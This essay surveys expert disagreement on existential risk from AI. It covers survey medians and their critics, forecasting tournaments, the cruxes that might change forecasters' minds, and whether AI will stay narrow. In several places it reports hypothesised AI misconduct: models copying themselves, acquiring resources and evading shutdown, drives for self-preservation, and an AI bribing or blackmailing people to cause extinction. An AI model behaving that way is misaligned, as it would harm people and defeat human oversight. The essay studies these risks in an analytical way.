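When the 2023 results came out, headlines reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer, which doesn't show how much the researchers agreed. The median would be 5% if all 100 researchers in a group gave that answer, but also if 49 said 0%, two said 5% and 49 said 50%. In the second case, the mean would be nearly 25%.

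The real answers were less extreme than in this example but still varied widely. In 2022, about a quarter of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at zero, and almost half put it at 10% or more. In 2023, the mean answer to the direct question about extinction was three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

Many respondents who expected one kind of outcome still gave some chance to the opposite extreme. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

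Respondents were also undecided about I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, rising to 60% within thirty years.

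### The people who did not answer

In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take part in a survey, and about 17,000 did not. If those who replied were mostly people already worried about AI, the results would be a poor guide to what the field as a whole thinks.

Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She is defending her own survey, but her evidence makes a large bias less likely. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents were paid, which should attract people who have no particular interest in extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

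Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invited researcher, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have made the results look less alarming.

The median respondent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. The best evidence that this figure doesn't just reflect the views of committed safety researchers comes from a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace then looked at those who had thought about it little or very little, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%.

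The same result makes the 5% less convincing as a forecast, however, because some of the respondents could not remember ever having thought about the subject. A person asked for the probability of something unfamiliar and terrible may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might as readily have written 0.1%. Grace responds to doubts about such guesses by arguing that governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and that the guesses of well-informed people are better than unstated ones. But she recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and analysing the risk more carefully.

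### Why Thomas Dietterich refused to take part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

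His objection applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes, which assumes that such machines will exist. A researcher who thinks they are impossible cannot say so in her answer, and a newspaper may then report it as if she expected them. The objection does not apply to the direct question about extinction, because someone who thinks nobody will ever build a dangerous machine could answer 0%. The median was 5% on both questions, and the mean was higher on the extinction question, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results.

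Dietterich also complained that the survey concentrated on how much to worry, when the field needed careful analysis of each risk and of policies to reduce it. He doubted that most respondents were doing such analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their figures. He is surely right, since a respondent could produce in a few seconds the same 5% that Joseph Carlsmith reached in a long report.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. A more detailed scenario might not have helped, because the only version of the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, got the highest estimates.

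Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected the survey attracted junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard. She also noted that Grace had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have put other dangers first. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received some of its funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI. Grace said she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

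Refusals like Dietterich's bias the results slightly, because the people who refuse think the subject has been given too much importance. Grace says she knows of a few cases. From a tiny informal poll, she guessed that such refusals might account for about 10% of the people who did not take part, though she thinks the real figure is probably lower.

### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked a more open question in a survey first published in 2025. More than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries took part, and the team asked them, "What worries you most about AI?" They could write whatever they liked. Ananya Karanam read thousands of the replies and sorted them by topic. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the results for 3,718 of them:

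| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment of people | 1.0% |

Karanam concludes that AI researchers' concerns are more immediate and more varied than headlines about extinction suggest. Her colleagues, who wanted to correct a similar impression, wrote that the range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

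The 3.4% partly reflects how Karanam sorted the answers. Permanently losing control of AI would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but she put many answers about control under other headings. Alignment and control, existential risk and disempowerment add up to 8.4%. The true combined share must be somewhat lower, because one answer could count under several topics and some worries about alignment have nothing to do with extinction. It might still be close to the share for malicious use, the most common worry.

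The survey also had a low response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4%. AI Impacts criticises the team, too, for choosing whom to invite by a method that outsiders can't check. Grace was comparing the survey with her own, but a 4% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias.

The question was about researchers' greatest worry, and most named something other than existential risk. This does not show that 97% of them think AI poses no such risk. Only 1.4% of the answers mentioned energy and resources, for example, though hardly any AI researcher doubts that data centres use a lot of electricity.

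Imagine that 100 researchers answer both surveys. Asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, they reply as follows:

| Probability they give | Number of researchers | Number who name extinction as their greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | 29 | 0 |
| 50% | 13 | 3 |

The median of the 100 answers is 5%, because the 50th and 51st, counting from the lowest, are both 5%. Forty-two of the answers are at least 10%, which is close to the real result. But only 3% of respondents name extinction when asked what worries them most.

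None of these people is necessarily confused. Priya, a lecturer who says 10%, thinks a catastrophe is a real possibility this century, but she writes "fraud" because last month somebody used a clone of her father's voice to steal his savings. Another gives extinction a 50% chance but writes "a few companies controlling everything", because he thinks that is how the catastrophe would start. Someone else could give extinction only a 1% chance and still name it as her greatest worry, because it would be so much worse than anything else on the list.

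A journalist who reads only Grace's survey may be misled into thinking that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, and one who reads only Karanam's into thinking that they have dismissed the idea. Somebody would have to ask the same people both questions to test whether the two surveys conflict.

The Metafact poll that Alan Bundy answered has the same problem, because the eight of its ten experts who chose "unlikely" or "extremely unlikely" could all have put the risk at 5% or less without dismissing it. MacDonald tries to strengthen the result by ranking the experts according to how often other researchers cite them, and adds Yann LeCun to the sceptics although LeCun did not answer the poll. For fairness, he adds Eliezer Yudkowsky to the other side, but not Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. With so few respondents and a free choice of extra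 names, this method could produce almost any result.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Neither Grace nor Karanam set out to explain why researchers disagree. Severin Field tried to do so with a survey of 111 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS. About 10% of those he invited replied. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked them how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are seven of them, with the average score for each group:

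| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
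| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect future systems to have a drive for self-preservation, and they tend to want researchers to take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

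The correlations show that these beliefs often go together, but not that the field is split into two camps. The academics' average scores were mostly close to 3, the neutral answer. If 77% of respondents think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both. These views are compatible, since a researcher may believe that colleagues should work on a danger and that newspapers exaggerate it.

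Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the other respondents to expect AI systems to have drives for self-preservation, but far less likely to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. This suggests that the groups disagree more about whether people could stop a machine that resisted than about whether it would resist. However, Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, so a few different replies could change these results.

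Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to survive and gain power. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In his summary, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% had heard of it. People who knew less about such ideas were less concerned. For example, the survey asked about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with the term, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

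Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of some people, but the link between familiarity and concern does not show which side is right. Concern could lead to familiarity rather than result from it, since people who find an argument convincing go on to read more about it, and some make a career of it. Similarly, people who know a lot of astrological terms are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this is not evidence that astrology is true.

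A sceptic could also point out that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and argue that their fears come from not understanding how the systems work. This argument would be as good as Field's and just as inconclusive. Respondents could also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of them expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them hardly knew the name of the theory that predicts this.

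People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.23). Differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. Grace's results also fit poorly with Field's explanation, since people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else.

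To test more directly whether ignorance of the arguments explained the scepticism, Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random: a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast *Situational Awareness*, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The result gives no support to the idea that the disagreement would disappear if everyone read the same introduction. However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because one short passage is a weak treatment and only 87 people got past this stage.

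### Since 2023

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed no post about them in May 2026. The 2023 answers therefore remain the usual point of comparison. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's direct question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' 10% is twice the researchers' median, but it is hardly independent evidence. Kauk points out that the models probably repeat material from their training data, including published polls of experts, and that their developers' choices also affect the answers.

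Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey expected that within ten years AI would have an even chance of managing most of the 39 tasks she listed. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the few they thought would take longer, but AI produced a computer-checked solution to one in 2026, less than three years after the survey. Respondents who gave a low estimate of the risk because they thought such abilities were decades away now have a reason to raise it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. A new survey might therefore produce higher figures than in 2023.

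In the most recent survey, which was about policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026). "Slowing or stopping" covers a wide range of views. Field had offered his respondents four choices: never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or go as fast as possible. Someone who chose the third might well say she favoured slowing down, though she would be content to see AGI within a few years. She might also want a slower pace because of unemployment or cyberattacks, and put the chance of extinction at 1%. Another researcher may put it at 20% but oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful developers to take the lead. A majority for slowing down is therefore compatible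 with almost any median P(doom).

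## What happened when sceptics and worried experts forecast and argued together

People who answer a survey don't have to defend their figures to anyone who disagrees. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had specialists and sceptical forecasters argue for months, and offered prizes for accuracy and good reasoning. In 2023 it repeated the exercise with fewer people and a single topic, AI. The participants came to understand each other's arguments fairly well but hardly changed their minds.

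### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI or on other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but that can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Over four stages, participants made forecasts and then revised them in teams, and each team summarised its main arguments.

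The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest. The method is based on the assumption that someone who reasons well about a question can also tell what other careful people will conclude. But knowing the group also helps. Superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

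These were the median probabilities for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Neither covers a future in which people survive under the control of machines, so the figures leave out part of what Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers.

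The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Experts were gloomier about the other threats too, but the two groups differed most about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%.

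Superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Part of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when assuming that AGI would exist by 2070, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Agreeing on a date would therefore have cut the ratio between the two groups' medians from about nine to six, leaving most of the disagreement unexplained.

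*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the format might be to blame, because many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little to absorb them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI was hype, so he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

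### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute designed its second project partly to answer such complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

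Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics among the 22 participants read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who thinks this may be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

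Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse of the population or the world economy that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

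Even this slight convergence owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the public and governments had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition of a catastrophe.

Misunderstanding does not explain the result either. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and what people wrote for their opponents largely matched what the opponents wrote for themselves. The dispute also went beyond whether a few people might survive in remote places. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics still gave a median of 1% and the worried experts 32%.

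The gap between the medians shows that intelligent people can spend weeks on the same arguments, describe them accurately and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. But the institute picked people who disagreed strongly and could explain why, so the gap does not measure how divided AI researchers are in general.

### Scoring a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions that would usually be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change someone's estimate. They spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four.

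A good crux must be uncertain as well as important. If an AI killed a million people next year, any sceptic would be alarmed. But a sceptic who thinks this is almost impossible doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

The report describes two participants it calls Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. The crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off.

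| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers conclude this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael supplied the first two rows, and the researchers calculated the third. Yael's overall estimate must equal the weighted average of her estimates for the two outcomes: 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9.

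To get a single probability for the testers' finding, Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two participants' odds, which gives 22.2%. The two participants should therefore expect to disagree by about 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points after 2030, one point less than before. The researchers score disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, and report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

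This was the best crux anyone found for bringing the two sides together. If the testers do find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than when they started. The expected convergence comes entirely from the more likely outcome, in which the testers don't find them and Yael becomes a little less worried.

### What would have changed their minds

The next table gives median answers to the METR question and some of the others. The starting medians were about 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

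| By 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that models can copy themselves, get resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
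| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

The sceptics wanted demonstrations. Evidence that models could evade shutdown would have made the median sceptic ten times more worried, but a theoretical solution to alignment would have made no difference. The concerned group thought such a solution would remove nearly all the risk. Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. The median sceptic would not have been swayed if alignment researchers had changed their minds, but for the concerned group, whether those researchers would do so was the most informative of the questions due to be resolved by 2030.

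Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. It made no difference to the median participant on either side whether American economic growth would average 4%, or whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

These answers change easily. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two separate events, their median estimate of the risk if that happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%. People are also apparently not very good at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

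### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a much longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
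| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Over the whole period the two groups were surprisingly close, at 30% and 40%. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

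The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as driving has for longer than many expected. Robots might lag behind software. Societies might also develop powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The sceptics gave this about a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

The two sides seem to disagree about more than dates. The wider range of outcomes includes some that people could recover from, and the extra four centuries would give people time to make mistakes and correct them. The sides were furthest apart on what AI itself might do. The concerned group's median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, six hundred times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%.

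### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Across this result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

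Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

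In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. That is consistent with the forecast, though the panel probably didn't expect it so soon.

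The panel has since come to expect faster change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more in response to events than to the arguments of 2022.

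Experts in the same survey forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Superforecasters and experts both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it does, superforecasters now expect it in 2047, slightly earlier than the experts, who expect it in 2050. Strictly speaking, both groups were predicting when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its *Introducing LEAP* after readers spotted a mistake of this kind.

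In May and June 2026, the panel also forecast harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

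### Whether the misses discredit the low estimates

A critic of the superforecasters can argue that they were wrong on the only forecasts that anyone has been able to check. Some sceptics in the 2023 project openly relied on their expectation that progress would be slow. One, James, wrote that AGI "is much harder than experts think, and will take longer". If that was why he put the risk so low, he should now put it higher.

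A defender of the sceptics can reply that winning a mathematics medal is very different from being able to kill everyone. Most of the sceptics' other reasons, such as the difficulty of reaching every human being and the likelihood that people would fight back, don't depend on how fast AI learns mathematics. The participants had also considered a similar case in advance. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, and said that its doing so would hardly change their estimate of the risk. The concerned group expected to become slightly less worried if it happened.

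The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. This finding helps the defender only a little, because many of the questions were about subjects other than AI, and someone can predict the price of hydrogen well without knowing much about AI.

The superforecasters' answers suggest how large the correction should be. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% if AGI exists by 2070. Someone who shared their reasoning but has since become certain of AGI by that date should therefore raise her estimate to 1%, which is still far below 20%. To go higher, she would need to change her mind about how AI would behave or how well people would respond.

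The misses count more heavily against extreme confidence. Advances in language models lay behind all four AI results, so they amount to rather less than four separate mistakes. But forecasters who were this surprised within three years should be wary of calling anything about AI a one-in-a-million chance, as the median superforecaster did for extinction by 2030.

### Where the two sides parted

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics tend to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Each group then multiplies the probabilities and gets a small number, which for sceptics is the chance of extinction and for concerned people the chance of survival.

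Rosenberg and colleagues also identified four questions about AI and society on which the two sides gave different answers:

- **How long will it take until AI is far more capable than people in every relevant area?** The concerned group thought AI would speed up its own development. The sceptics expected robotics, missing breakthroughs and slow adoption to hold it back.
- **How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?** The sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no compelling reason to think them likely. The concerned group thought that many different goals would give an AI a reason to remove people or take the resources they need.
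- **Would killing everyone remain difficult for an advanced AI?** The sceptics pointed to people in remote places and to the costs and risks of violence. The concerned group thought an AI could work through computer systems, or bribe and blackmail people, without needing robots.
- **How well will society respond to the danger?** The sceptics expected early harm to provoke a strong reaction. The concerned group feared that competition would make companies and governments careless.

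## Whether AI will stay narrow

Many sceptics in the forecasting projects expected AI to keep lacking some human ability. Alan Bundy held a strong form of this view in 2017. He predicted that AI systems would remain superb in one area and hopeless elsewhere, and that the areas where they were hopeless would shrink but never disappear. The first prediction has turned out to be wrong, but the second is still right.

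The examples in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* suggest a fair test of Bundy's first prediction. Deep Blue could not drive, and the driverless car Tartan Racing could not play chess, so a single system that did well in fields with little in common would count against the prediction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is such a system. In 2026 it translated a new proof about the flow of fluids into a form that a computer could check, and it answered research questions in eleven areas of theoretical physics. It also writes software and holds conversations. IBM was building a separate version of Watson for each job, but OpenAI did not have to do this with Astra.

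### How one model came to do many jobs

Engineers built each machine in Bundy's examples around its task. Deep Blue's programmers specified how it should judge a chess position, and AlphaGo trained only on Go. A large language model starts by learning to predict the next word of a text, a task that touches on nearly every subject.

Melanie Mitchell describes in The Yale Review how developers train a language model. They feed it text with the last word missing, and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then compares these probabilities with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that word more likely next time. Developers repeat this over enormous numbers of web pages, books and transcripts. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion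 parameters.

Developers don't have to specify which skills the model learns. As Tayyar Madabushi points out, a model can predict the next step of a recipe well only if it somehow keeps track of the dish, the ingredients and what the cook has already done. Predicting the last line of a calculation requires some algebra. The same parameters store all of this, so what the model learns from one subject can help it with another.

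A model with only this training continues texts but isn't much good at completing tasks. Developers next use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. AlphaGo also learned this way, but only from games of Go. Developers train language models on many thousands of problems in mathematics, programming and science, so the training favours habits that help with all of them, such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end.

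Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a harness, a program that gives it tools. The model writes a command, such as a search or a piece of code. The harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. A model that is unreliable at long multiplication can write a short program to do the calculation.

Bundy expected people to run a coalition of narrow systems, each automating a small task. An AI agent that uses a search engine, a calculator and a proof checker runs such a coalition itself, which Bundy thought would be left to people.

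Many large models contain a kind of switch, which a defender of Bundy might say is the Big Switch. For each word or part of a word, a small component picks a few sub-networks from a large collection and combines their outputs. Bundy objected that a switch could not combine several mental processes in one task. His objection does not apply to this arrangement, because developers train the switch and the sub-networks together, and the switch chooses again for every word.

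### Mathematics, including Bundy's own field

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

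OpenAI's staff also guided the agents. They gave different groups different versions of the problem and included some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, told them about that solution, and used the company's coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The head of a laboratory guides junior researchers in much the same way. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and described it as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

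A result in October needed much less help. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which resembles choosing party guests under rules such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". The problem is to determine whether any guest list satisfies every rule. With n possible guests there are 2^n lists to try, about a billion for 30 guests. Cleverer methods can take fewer steps, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn), where c is some fixed number above zero. Many computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard too.

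OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an AI-generated algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central idea on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model produces). OpenAI's agents had used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, more than nine thousand times as many.

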